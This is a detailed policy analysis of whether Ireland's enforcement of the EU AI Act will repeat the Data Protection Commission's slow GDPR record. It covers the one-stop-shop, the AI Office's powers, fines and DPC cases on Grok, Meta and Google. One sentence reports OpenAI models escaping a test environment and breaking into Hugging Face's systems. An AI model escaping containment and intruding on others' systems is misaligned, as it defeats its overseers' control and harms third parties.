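# Whether Ireland's enforcement of the EU AI Act will repeat its GDPR record

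## How the GDPR and the AI Act decide which country's regulator acts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has applied since May 2018, and the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Both bind companies in all 27 member states and leave much of the enforcement to national regulators. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and others run their European business from Ireland, so their main regulator under the GDPR is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which critics have long accused of moving slowly and punishing lightly. In July 2026 Ireland enacted its own law for enforcing the AI Act, which spreads the work over 15 existing authorities. Whether Ireland repeats its GDPR record depends first on whether the AI Act puts it in the same position, which for the largest firms it mostly does not.

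### Why the firms are in Ireland

Ireland has competed for foreign investment for decades. Its tax rate on trading profits has been 12.5% since 2003, though the largest groups have paid at least 15% since 2024. Its workforce speaks English, its courts follow a common law familiar to American lawyers, and a state agency, IDA Ireland, recruits foreign companies. Apple opened a plant in Cork in 1980, Google came to Dublin in 2003, and Facebook chose the city for its international headquarters in 2008.

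Those dates are relevant to the charge of forum shopping, which means choosing where to be established or certified to get a more lenient or convenient regulator. Companies that arrived ten years or more before the GDPR applied are very unlikely to have chosen Ireland for the way it would enforce the regulation. But a group with offices in several countries can forum shop without moving, by shifting decision-making power from one office to another. Under the GDPR, that may be enough to change its regulator.

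### The GDPR's one-stop-shop

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a firm active in several EU countries answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its "main establishment". This is normally the place of its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the firm processes personal data, and has the power to carry out those decisions, that office counts instead. If a firm has no establishment in the EU, every national regulator may act against it.

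The definition determined which regulator could act against Google. In January 2019 the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €50 million after finding that the Dublin office did not yet have decision-making power over the processing at issue. That month Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, and the DPC became its regulator.

The regulator of the main establishment is the lead authority. Regulators in other countries become "concerned" authorities if the processing substantially affects their residents or if they have received a complaint. They pass cross-border complaints to the lead authority, which investigates and then sends them a draft decision. The GDPR tells it to do so without delay but sets no number of months. (A supplementary EU regulation adopted in November 2025 will bring time limits from April 2027.)

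Once the draft is out, the deadlines are tight. The concerned authorities have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead authority accepts the objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of all EU data protection regulators, which has a month to settle it by a two-thirds majority. The EDPB can take a second month for a complex case, and after that a simple majority is enough. The lead authority must then issue a final decision within a month, following the EDPB's ruling, and it imposes any fine itself, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

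Other regulators can therefore do more about a weak draft decision from the Irish regulator than about a missing one. They can toughen a draft, as they did in several disputed cases, but they cannot write the decision themselves. Their only alternative is an urgency procedure, which lets an authority impose measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask the EDPB for a quick ruling.

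### What the AI Act covers, and from when

*Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for the Irish parliament, describes how the AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems are lawful but must meet requirements on risk assessment, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, such as making sure a chatbot's users know they are talking to a machine. Most software, such as spam filters, carries few or no obligations. General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which developers build into many products, have their own chapter.

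The timetable changed in 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late, and because member states were late in setting up their authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. These are the dates after the change:

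| Rules | Examples | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Added prohibitions | AI-made intimate images of real people without consent, child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | Documentation, copyright, systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | Disclosing that a chatbot is a machine, marking generated content | 2 August 2026 (marking: 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) |
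| High-risk AI systems in listed uses | Recruitment, education, border control | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI systems in regulated products | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Summaries written before July can give the wrong dates. In June, Lynch and Davis dated the ban on "nudifier" apps to 2 August 2026, four months too early. A large exemption also covers high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply. These systems need not comply until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

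### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act follows the model of product safety law, in which each country polices the goods on sale in its own territory. Every member state must name at least one market surveillance authority. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that these authorities check AI systems after they reach the market and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. The Act has no one-stop shop, so the location of a provider's headquarters does not decide which of these authorities may act.

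Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, sets out the procedure in Article 79. An authority with sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct or withdraw it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority restricts or removes the system on its national market and notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take appropriate measures of their own.

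If there is an objection, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the authority and the company and decide whether the measure was justified. It has six months from the notification to do so, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. If the measure was justified, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, the state that took the measure must withdraw it.

Under the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, a German authority can act without waiting for a draft decision from Dublin, and Ireland has to object if it disagrees. But Articles 79 and 81 provide no way to compel an idle authority to open a case. Complainants are also in a weaker position. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work, whereas the GDPR lets people go to court when a regulator ignores them.

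The AI Act gives the Commission, not national authorities, sole responsibility for supervising providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission does this through the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission. It can demand documents, test a model, ask for access to source code and require a provider to restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect.

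### What the Omnibus moved to Brussels

A chatbot or search tool built on top of an AI model is an "AI system". Where the same company made both the model and the system, the original Act let the European AI Office monitor and supervise the system with all the powers of a market surveillance authority, but did not reserve this role for the office. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union later made the role exclusive to the office and widened it. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

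Article 75(1) now covers two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model where the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the system and the model. A firm therefore cannot avoid Article 75(1) by placing the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, a legal category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which would bring it under the Commission's supervision by this route as well.

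The exceptions attach only to systems built on the provider's own model. National authorities keep:

- AI in products under EU product law, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide, within limits;
- systems for the administration of justice.

Recruitment is not on the list. The European AI Office can supervise a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses one of these systems in its work, only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. National authorities supervise other deployers.

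For Ireland, this removes much of what made the GDPR contentious. Under the AI Act, the European AI Office now supervises the assistants that Google, Meta or Microsoft build on their own models, as well as the AI inside the largest platforms. But national authorities now depend on that one office to act. An authority with well-founded suspicions about one of these systems can ask the office to act, and the office must reply within four months, but it can refuse if it gives reasons. Under the GDPR, the other authorities concerned can at least force a vote on a draft decision they object to.

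### Whether the European AI Office can carry the load

The office is small for this job. Stan reported in late July 2026 that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cites a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which gave totals of more than 140 staff in the office and over 40 in its AI safety unit. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that 38 more were coming. In early October, Uuk was still citing a New York Times figure of about 40 for the safety unit. The recruits may not have arrived, they may have gone elsewhere, or the figure may have been out of date.

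Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* called the office significantly under-resourced and cited the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030. That analysis predates the final Omnibus, which added classes of finished products to the office's workload. The legislators included a duty to give the office adequate resources, but they named no figure and did not change the EU's budget procedure.

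Complaints about the pace of enforcement have also started. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The powers were then about two months old, which is early to judge any regulator. Some of the frustration is about what the law covers rather than the office's effort. When OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before release.

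### One company under both laws

A hypothetical company has its only EU base in Dublin and makes its decisions about personal data there. It offers a chatbot built on its own general-purpose AI model and sells a recruitment tool that a German employer uses to rank applicants.

If German users complain under the GDPR that the company unlawfully trained its model on their conversations, a German regulator can receive the complaint. The DPC, as lead authority, investigates it, drafts the decision and imposes any fine. The German regulators can object and take the dispute to the EDPB. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so the DPC keeps this role even when the European Commission supervises the chatbot under the AI Act.

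The outcome is different for the recruitment tool, where a German regulator leads and the DPC is a concerned authority. The employer decides why and how to process the applicants' data, so it is the "controller" and the Dublin company is its "processor". When a case involves both, the regulator of the controller's main establishment leads. If the Dublin company reused the applicants' data for its own purposes, for example to train its model, it would become a controller for that processing and the DPC would lead on it.

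Under the AI Act, only the European AI Office can investigate and fine the company if the chatbot fails to tell users that it is a machine. The fine can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Office also supervises the underlying model. The Irish and German market surveillance authorities cannot fine the company over the chatbot or the model, but either can send a request to the Office.

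Which regulator supervises the recruitment tool depends on the model it runs on. If the company built the tool on its own general-purpose AI model, the European AI Office has exclusive competence over the company, while a German authority supervises the employer. If the company licensed another firm's model, or trained a narrow one just for ranking applicants, the national authorities are competent. An odd result is that a company could change its supervisor by changing its model supplier. Where national authorities are competent, the German authority can evaluate the tool, order changes, take it off the German market and fine the Dublin company. An Irish authority can act as well. The Act provides for such overlaps by requiring an authority that sets a fine to consider any fines other market surveillance authorities have already imposed for the same infringement.

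None of these authorities can enforce the high-risk requirements against the tool before 2 December 2027. If it is on the market by then, they still cannot enforce them until its design changes significantly. For now, the tool mainly has to comply with the prohibitions.

### Where the choice of country may still count

Access to the company is probably the most important advantage that the local regulator still has. A market surveillance authority has a right to the documentation and training data of a high-risk AI system, if necessary by remote access, and to the source code when other checks have failed. A company in Dublin that cooperates can therefore satisfy a German authority remotely. If the company doesn't cooperate, German officials have no power to enter its buildings in Ireland, where the files and engineers are. They must ask an Irish authority for help under the EU's market surveillance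 rules, and the speed of the case then depends partly on how promptly that authority responds.

The European AI Office depends less on Ireland, but still to a significant degree. Under an article added to the Act by the Omnibus, it can enter a company's premises anywhere in the Union, question staff and seal records. It must first tell the local market surveillance authority and, where national law requires it, apply for a court's permission. The court may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. If the company obstructs the inspectors, the national authority must assist them, with the police if necessary. The office can also ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, and may well do so because its safety unit has only about 40 people.

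Certification gives providers less room to seek out a lenient country. Some high-risk AI systems need approval from a "notified body", an independent certifier vetted by a national authority. A provider may generally choose a certifier in any member state, so a lax one in a single country could open the whole EU market. But among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently call for an outside certifier, so the recruitment tool would not need one. The European AI Office takes charge of any third-party assessment of systems under its exclusive competence, and the certifier works on the Commission's behalf. The choice of certifier therefore remains mainly for AI in products such as medical devices, whose manufacturers already had that choice before the AI Act.

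Regulatory sandboxes are the newest opportunity for companies to choose among regulators. A sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a plan agreed with the regulator. Each member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others, and the European AI Office may open its own for the systems it supervises. A company that keeps to the plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for that work. Participation in one country's sandbox is meant to have the same legal effect throughout the Union, so a company under national supervision has reason to look for the most accommodating sandbox. The Commission is to set common rules to keep sandboxes from differing too much between countries, but each national authority will still agree the individual plans and give the guidance.

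## The Data Protection Commission's GDPR record since 2018

The DPC has been the lead authority for most of the large technology firms for eight years, which is long enough to judge it by its results. It is slow, and companies have paid almost none of the fines it has imposed. The evidence on leniency is more mixed. Until 2023, other regulators repeatedly forced the DPC to toughen its decisions, but some of its largest recent decisions went through without a vote.

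### Complaints, inquiries and fines

By the end of 2025, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had received 2,189 cross-border complaints and was lead authority for 1,927 of them, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Two thirds of those 1,927 came from people who had first complained to a regulator in another country. The DPC had closed 1,519 of the 1,927 (79%), but the backlog grew in 2025, when it received 315 new complaints and closed 208.

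Of those 208, 163 ended in "amicable resolution", where the company does something that satisfies the complainant, such as handing over a copy of their data, and the DPC makes no finding. Only six led to a formal decision. The DPC found no breach in two of these. In the other four, it reprimanded the company but did not fine it.

The large fines come from statutory inquiries, which the DPC opens after a complaint or on its own initiative. At the end of 2025 it had 87 open, 53 of them cross-border. It finished four large inquiries that year, but three concerned Irish public bodies. The fourth concerned TikTok's transfers of user data to China.

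The table shows how long some of these cases took, measured from the opening of the inquiry. The Facebook and Instagram cases are instead measured from the date of the complaints, and the Dublin education board's case from the date it reported a data breach.

| Case | Start | Final decision | Time taken | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency | December 2018 | September 2021 | 2 years 9 months | €225 million |
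| Facebook and Instagram, advertising | May 2018 | December 2022 | 4 years 7 months | €390 million |
| LinkedIn, advertising | 2018 | October 2024 | about 6 years | €310 million |
| TikTok, transfers to China | September 2021 | April 2025 | 3 years 7 months | €530 million |
| City of Dublin Education and Training Board, data breach | November 2018 | June 2025 | 6 years 7 months | €125,000 |
| Google, location data | February 2020 | September 2026 | 6 years 7 months | €403 million |

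The inquiry covered Google's conduct up to February 2020, and the decision came more than six years later. The Data Protection Commission (2026) found that Google had used location data unlawfully, kept it too long and failed to explain how it used it. The fine brought the total since 2018 to about €4.5 billion, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). That is less than half of one percent. An Irish court must confirm every fine before the DPC can collect it, and companies do not have to pay while they appeal.

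The DPC's budget was €11.7 million in 2018, €16.9 million in 2020, €23.2 million in 2022, about €28 million in 2024 and €29.1 million in 2025. Its staff grew from about 110 at the end of 2018 to 295 at the end of 2025. Funding growth has slowed as demand has jumped. In 2025 the budget rose by about €1 million, or under 4%, while new cases of all kinds rose 45%.

### The WhatsApp decision

The DPC opened its WhatsApp inquiry to check whether the company told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. In December 2020 it sent the other regulators a draft that found serious breaches. The draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, according to Hunton's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations*. Eight regulators objected, and in June 2021 the DPC referred the dispute to the EDPB.

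In *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021), the other regulators on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) changed several of the DPC's draft findings about WhatsApp. The DPC had accepted WhatsApp's description of its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets a company use data without consent. The EDPB thought the description too vague and made the DPC add a breach. WhatsApp also converted the phone numbers of non-users in its users' address books into shortened codes. The DPC's draft did not treat these codes as personal data, but the EDPB held that they were. The EDPB also added a breach of the GDPR's general principle of transparency.

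The DPC had based its proposed fine on the gravest of several linked breaches, but the EDPB required a fine that reflected all of them and took account of the turnover of the whole Facebook group. The DPC then set the fine at €225 million, more than four times the top of its original range, including €90 million for the added breach of the transparency principle. The EDPB also cut WhatsApp's deadline to comply from six months to three.

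The Journal noted that the other regulators did not contest the vast majority of the DPC's findings. They mainly thought the DPC's fines were too low.

WhatsApp's challenge to the EDPB's decision is still before the EU courts. The General Court rejected it as inadmissible in December 2022, but the Court of Justice annulled that order in February 2026, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice upholds WhatsApp’s appeal*. The General Court must now hear the substance of the challenge, more than seven years after the inquiry began.

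### The Facebook and Instagram advertising decisions

The second dispute was more serious for the DPC because its peers rejected its reading of the law. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, an Austrian and a Belgian user complained about Facebook and Instagram through noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna founded by the campaigner Max Schrems. Meta had just rewritten its terms of service. It claimed that anyone who clicked "I accept" entered a contract, and that performing that contract required processing their data for personalised advertising. The complainants called this forced consent because anyone who refused lost access.

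The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* explains that the DPC found in its draft decisions that Meta had not told users clearly which legal ground it was relying on. The DPC proposed fines of €36 million for Facebook and €23 million for Instagram over this failure, according to Irish Legal News' *Facebook and Instagram fined €390m over GDPR breaches*. But it accepted that Meta could in principle rely on a contract, because personalised advertising was central to the bargain between Meta and its users. Ten of the 47 other regulators objected that Meta could provide a social network without such advertising.

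The EDPB rejected many of the objections in December 2022 but agreed with this one. It also added a breach of the fairness principle and ordered higher fines. The DPC's final decisions imposed €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, in total more than six times what it had proposed. Only €110 million of this was for the missing legal ground. Most of the rest was for transparency failures that the DPC had already found, but for which it had proposed fines of only €59 million.

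In July 2023 the Court of Justice took a view close to the EDPB's, holding in a German competition case against Meta that a company can rely on a contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. By then Meta had switched to a different legal ground and kept showing personalised ads. Norway's regulator then used the GDPR's urgency procedure, and in October 2023 the EDPB ordered the DPC to ban the practice throughout the European Economic Area.

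### The DPC's case against the EDPB

The EDPB had also told the DPC to open new investigations into whether Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were processing sensitive data, such as information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation. The DPC refused, arguing that the EDPB had no power to direct an independent national authority to carry out an "open-ended and speculative investigation", and sued in February 2023.

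The EU's General Court dismissed all three of the Data Protection Commission's actions in January 2025, in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025). The court reasoned that an objection to a draft decision may concern the scope of the investigation behind it, so when the EDPB upholds such an objection, it can order the lead authority to investigate further and produce another draft.

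A lead authority can therefore no longer protect a company, deliberately or not, by leaving a difficult question out of its draft decision. But the ruling came almost seven years after the original complaints, and the investigations in dispute still had to be carried out.

### How the critics count

The best-known figures come from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation in Dublin, which reported in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. It compared the cases Ireland led with the draft decisions Ireland had sent to other regulators, so complaints the DPC had settled did not count as resolved. The DPC counts every closed complaint as resolved, which gives its current figure of 79%. The ICCL's measure is a better guide to whether companies faced a ruling, and the DPC's to whether complainants got an answer.

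In 2023 the ICCL calculated that the EDPB had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in major EU cases. The percentage depends heavily on what is counted. Between 2020 and 2023 the EDPB settled eight disputes over Irish drafts and required some change in every one, a rate of 100%. Including the large cases that never went to a vote lowers the rate to roughly the ICCL's figure, and including every settled complaint makes it tiny. Counted by individual findings, the DPC did rather well in the WhatsApp case. Comparing Ireland with other countries may be fairer. Only one of the nine disputes the EDPB settled in those years concerned a draft from elsewhere, a French one. Ireland handles the biggest and most contested companies, so it would have had more disputes anyway, but that alone does not easily explain a ratio of eight to one.

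noyb has used a harsher measure. Schrems told an Irish parliamentary committee in 2021 that the DPC received about 10,000 complaints a year and planned six or seven decisions, so that 99.93% of complainants would get none. This overstates the problem. Many people who contact the DPC have no valid complaint or only want a company to answer them. In 2025, only 3,385 of the DPC's 16,160 new cases went on to complaint handling.

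In March 2021 the European Parliament criticised the DPC for closing most cases with a settlement and said that cases referred to Ireland in 2018 had not even reached a draft decision. In May it asked the European Commission to take Ireland to court. The Commission never did. In 2023, after the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, the Commission agreed to collect reports every two months on large cross-border inquiries in all member states.

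Recent figures most clearly support the criticism of the Data Protection Commission (DPC) over its use of settlements. The ICCL found in 2023 that the DPC had closed 83% of cross-border complaints through settlement, and the 2025 figures work out at 78%. The DPC argues that settlement is often the best outcome for the individual, which is surely right for someone who just wants their data. But Irish law treats a settled complaint as withdrawn, so a company can settle the same complaint with a hundred people, one at a time, without the DPC ever finding that it broke the law.

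### The case for the defence

The DPC has imposed most of the largest GDPR fines, including the largest, €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023 for transferring data to the United States. The main exception is Luxembourg's €746 million fine on Amazon in 2021. The DPC's defenders usually cite the size of its fines first, but the Meta fine is a poor example because the DPC's draft decision ordered Meta to stop the transfers without fining it, and the EDPB insisted on a fine.

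The TikTok fine is better evidence, because the DPC reached it with the agreement of the other regulators. It was also nearly half of the €1.15 billion in fines that, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*, all EU data protection authorities imposed in 2025. LinkedIn's €310 million fine in 2024 also went through without a vote. The DPC now seems to propose penalties its peers can accept, perhaps because it learned from the EDPB what they would otherwise impose.

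The DPC's argument about delay also has some merit, because companies fight it at every stage. In one case, a user asked Meta for data in 2018, and when the DPC issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, Meta went to court to challenge it. LinkedIn's appeal against its fine led to a three-day hearing in December 2025 on preliminary questions, such as whether the court could consider evidence that the DPC had never seen. TikTok told the DPC throughout its inquiry that it did not store European data in China, then admitted shortly before the final decision that some had been stored there.

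Appeals can be faster, though. In November 2025 the High Court paused the DPC's order that TikTok suspend its data transfers to China, on condition that TikTok did what it could to get its appeal heard quickly. The court ruled in June 2026, 13 months after the DPC's decision. It upheld the finding of a breach and the €530 million fine but told the DPC to reconsider the suspension order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). TikTok can keep transferring the data in the meantime.

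Other regulators are also slow. noyb complained about Spotify in January 2019 and had to sue the Swedish authority before it issued a fine in June 2023. noyb's analysis of EU figures found that only 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. More precise comparisons are difficult because countries count complaints and cases differently. The EDPB is trying to align their statistics. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* cites the EDPB's total of 414 cross-border cases in 2025, but for now that figure is not directly comparable with the DPC's 315 new complaints.

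### Which causes are Irish

The one-stop-shop sends many cases about the largest companies to Ireland, a country of about five million people, and the GDPR sets no deadline for a draft decision. Any Irish regulator would have struggled under these conditions. But in both the WhatsApp and the Facebook case, about three quarters of the total time had passed before the DPC sent a draft to other regulators, so the need to agree with them explains less of the delay than one might expect.

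The EU's new procedural regulation, adopted in November 2025, addresses that stage. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft, which can be extended by up to 12 months in complex cases, and 12 months in simple cases. It must also share a summary of the key issues early, so that disputes over scope emerge before the investigation is finished. The WhatsApp draft, which took two years, would have met the extended limit, but the Facebook draft, which took nearly three and a half, would not. noyb opposed the regulation, arguing that its deadlines were too long and its procedures so complicated that they could slow cases down.

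Purely Irish cases, in which no foreign regulator has a say, are also slow. In October 2019 the DPC opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. It finished its investigation reports in March 2021 but did not issue a draft decision until December 2025. The case involving the Dublin education board took more than six years, even though the board accepted all the findings against it. Part of the delay therefore comes from how the DPC organises its work, or from how much money and staff it has.

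Ireland also chose to require a court to confirm fines, though this is probably not the main obstacle to collecting them. When the Dublin board did not contest its fine, the Circuit Court confirmed it within six months of the decision. Long appeals are a bigger obstacle, and Ireland could reduce them by passing legislation to settle the questions LinkedIn has raised about what an appeal may cover.

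The government alone decides who is appointed to run the DPC. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows up to three commissioners, but Helen Dixon ran the DPC alone until February 2024, when Des Hogan and Dale Sunderland replaced her. In October 2025 the government filled the third post with Niamh Sweeney, who had worked in public policy at Facebook in Ireland and then at WhatsApp. noyb described her as a Meta lobbyist who would now regulate Meta, and more than 40 civil society groups asked for a new selection process. The ICCL complained to the European Commission that the process lacked safeguards against conflicts of interest, pointing to a lawyer on the selection panel who had acted for technology companies. The Commission replied that appointments were a matter for member states.

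By appointing Sweeney, the government gave critics a reason to distrust the DPC's next Meta decision, whatever it turns out to be. She used to work for Meta, which has faced the DPC in more of its largest cases than any other company. Regulators need people who know how these companies work, but the government could have found the same expertise in someone without that history. Sweeney is one of three decision-makers, and she made the Google decision jointly with her two colleagues, but Google never employed her.

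## How the Data Protection Commission has handled AI products

Many of the companies in the DPC's largest GDPR cases now make generative AI, so its handling of their AI products is the closest available test of how an Irish regulator might enforce the AI Act, although the European AI Office would supervise most of these products under the Act. The DPC has often persuaded companies to pause or change a product within weeks or months, but it is as slow as ever to decide whether they broke the law. None of its three inquiries into Google's and X's models had produced a decision by early December 2026.

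### Grok and the High Court

Grok is the chatbot on X, formerly Twitter. On 7 May 2024, X began training Grok's models on its European users' public posts, with sharing switched on by default. Engadget reported in *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* that X offered an opt-out from May, but CPO Magazine and the judge who heard the case both dated the opt-out to 16 July, ten weeks after X began using the posts.

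The DPC had been discussing the training with X but could not get it to stop. In early August it asked the High Court for an urgent order under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets the court suspend, restrict or prohibit processing. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) notes that the DPC had never used this power, and that no lead authority in any country had taken such a step. On 8 August X agreed to stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* (2024) reported in September that X had made the undertaking permanent and the court had struck out the case.

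X backed down within days of the DPC going to court, but its undertaking, as the DPC described it, covered only about 12 weeks of posts. Engadget read it as a promise never to train Grok on European users' public posts, which goes further than the DPC's description. Because the case ended by agreement, no court ruled on whether the training was lawful. noyb, which complained about X in nine countries that August, said the DPC had pursued missing safeguards and avoided the central question of legality.

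In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used its users' posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). At the end of that year it was still gathering information.

In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a second inquiry, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. This time the DPC became involved only after the harm, contacting X when press reports appeared and opening the inquiry some weeks later. By then X had restricted the feature under pressure from several governments. The inquiry will examine whether X assessed the risks in advance and built in protections.

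X has since become easier to persuade. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report, the DPC objected in November to X training its models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X suspended the practice at the DPC's request. The 2024 court case may have helped by showing X that the DPC is willing to go to court.

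### Meta's training and the EDPB's opinion

Meta planned to start training its AI models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in Europe on 26 June 2024. It relied on its legitimate interests and let users opt out. noyb complained in 11 countries that Meta needed people's consent. On 14 June Meta agreed to the DPC's request to pause the plan. Kelly and O'Shea point out that the DPC did not have to go to court.

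The DPC then had to decide whether legitimate interests could justify this kind of training. In September 2024 it asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, which lets any regulator put a question of general importance to the EDPB. Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes this as the DPC's first such request. The DPC asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, whether legitimate interests can justify training and using a model, and what happens to a model whose developer trained it unlawfully. It said it wanted EU-wide harmonisation and timely clarity (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

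The DPC may also have asked the EDPB for an opinion because of the Facebook and Instagram advertising cases, in which the other regulators rejected its view of Meta's legal ground only after it had drafted its decisions. By asking first this time, the DPC got those regulators to commit to a reading of the law before it told Meta anything. An opinion does not settle an individual case, but if a regulator departs from one, others can take the matter to the EDPB for a binding decision. A less generous interpretation is that the DPC wanted to share responsibility for a decision that would be unpopular either way. Both motives are plausible, and sharing responsibility was sensible in either case because a dispute at the end would have taken longer.

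Under the opinion, issued in December 2024, legitimate interests can justify training a model if the company has a lawful interest, needs the data to pursue it, and does not override people's rights. But the opinion left regulators to apply that test to each model, so the DPC still had to decide Meta's case itself.

Meta sent the DPC updated documents in February 2025. The DPC's annual report for 2025 lists what changed after its review:

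- Meta notified all users again and gave them more time to object;
- the objection form became easier to use and worked inside the apps;
- users received information on switching all their published posts from public to private;
- Meta updated its measures to remove identifying details and to filter both the training data and the model's output.

The DPC set out the improvements in a public statement on 21 May 2025 and did not try to stop the training, which began on 27 May. Users had gained 11 months and better ways to object, but noyb wanted Meta to use their posts only if they agreed. Earlier that month, noyb had sent Meta a formal warning letter threatening an injunction and a claim for damages.

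A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order against the training. The court refused on 23 May. It found, after a summary examination, that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, and noted that the DPC's assessment was consistent with this finding. Hamburg's regulator had started an urgency procedure to block the training for German users, but dropped it a few days after the ruling in favour of a common European approach.

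The Data Protection Commission (DPC) says it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's AI training, yet the Cologne court treated the DPC's position as support for Meta. The DPC's choice not to intervene therefore carried some legal weight, even though it had made no formal decision that a user could challenge.

The DPC also required Meta to report on how well its safeguards work. In May 2025 the DPC expected this report in October, but the DPC's annual report says only that Meta must submit it after completing a training run with European data.

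### Google's PaLM 2

In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of Bard, its first chatbot, after the DPC said it had not seen an assessment of the risks to people's data. Bard, which ran on Google's PaLM 2 model, launched in the EU a month later with clearer information and more user controls.

The formal inquiry has been much slower. In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) began examining whether Google had carried out any required data protection impact assessment before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2. The GDPR requires a company to do this assessment before any high-risk processing, identifying the risks and how it will reduce them. The question is narrow and should depend largely on documents. Almost 27 months later, the DPC has announced no decision, and its annual report does not list the inquiry among the large cross-border cases that concluded or reached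 a key stage in 2025.

Fortune (2024) pointed out that Gemini had already replaced PaLM 2 when the inquiry opened. A decision could still clarify when other developers must assess a model, but it will come too late to change PaLM 2. The informal request in 2023 delayed a product and improved it for users, while the inquiry has so far changed nothing they could notice.

### The DPC's study of its own supervision

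Most of the Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) work on AI takes place in private, before a product launches. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a study of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which a company presents its plans and risk assessments and DPC staff recommend changes.

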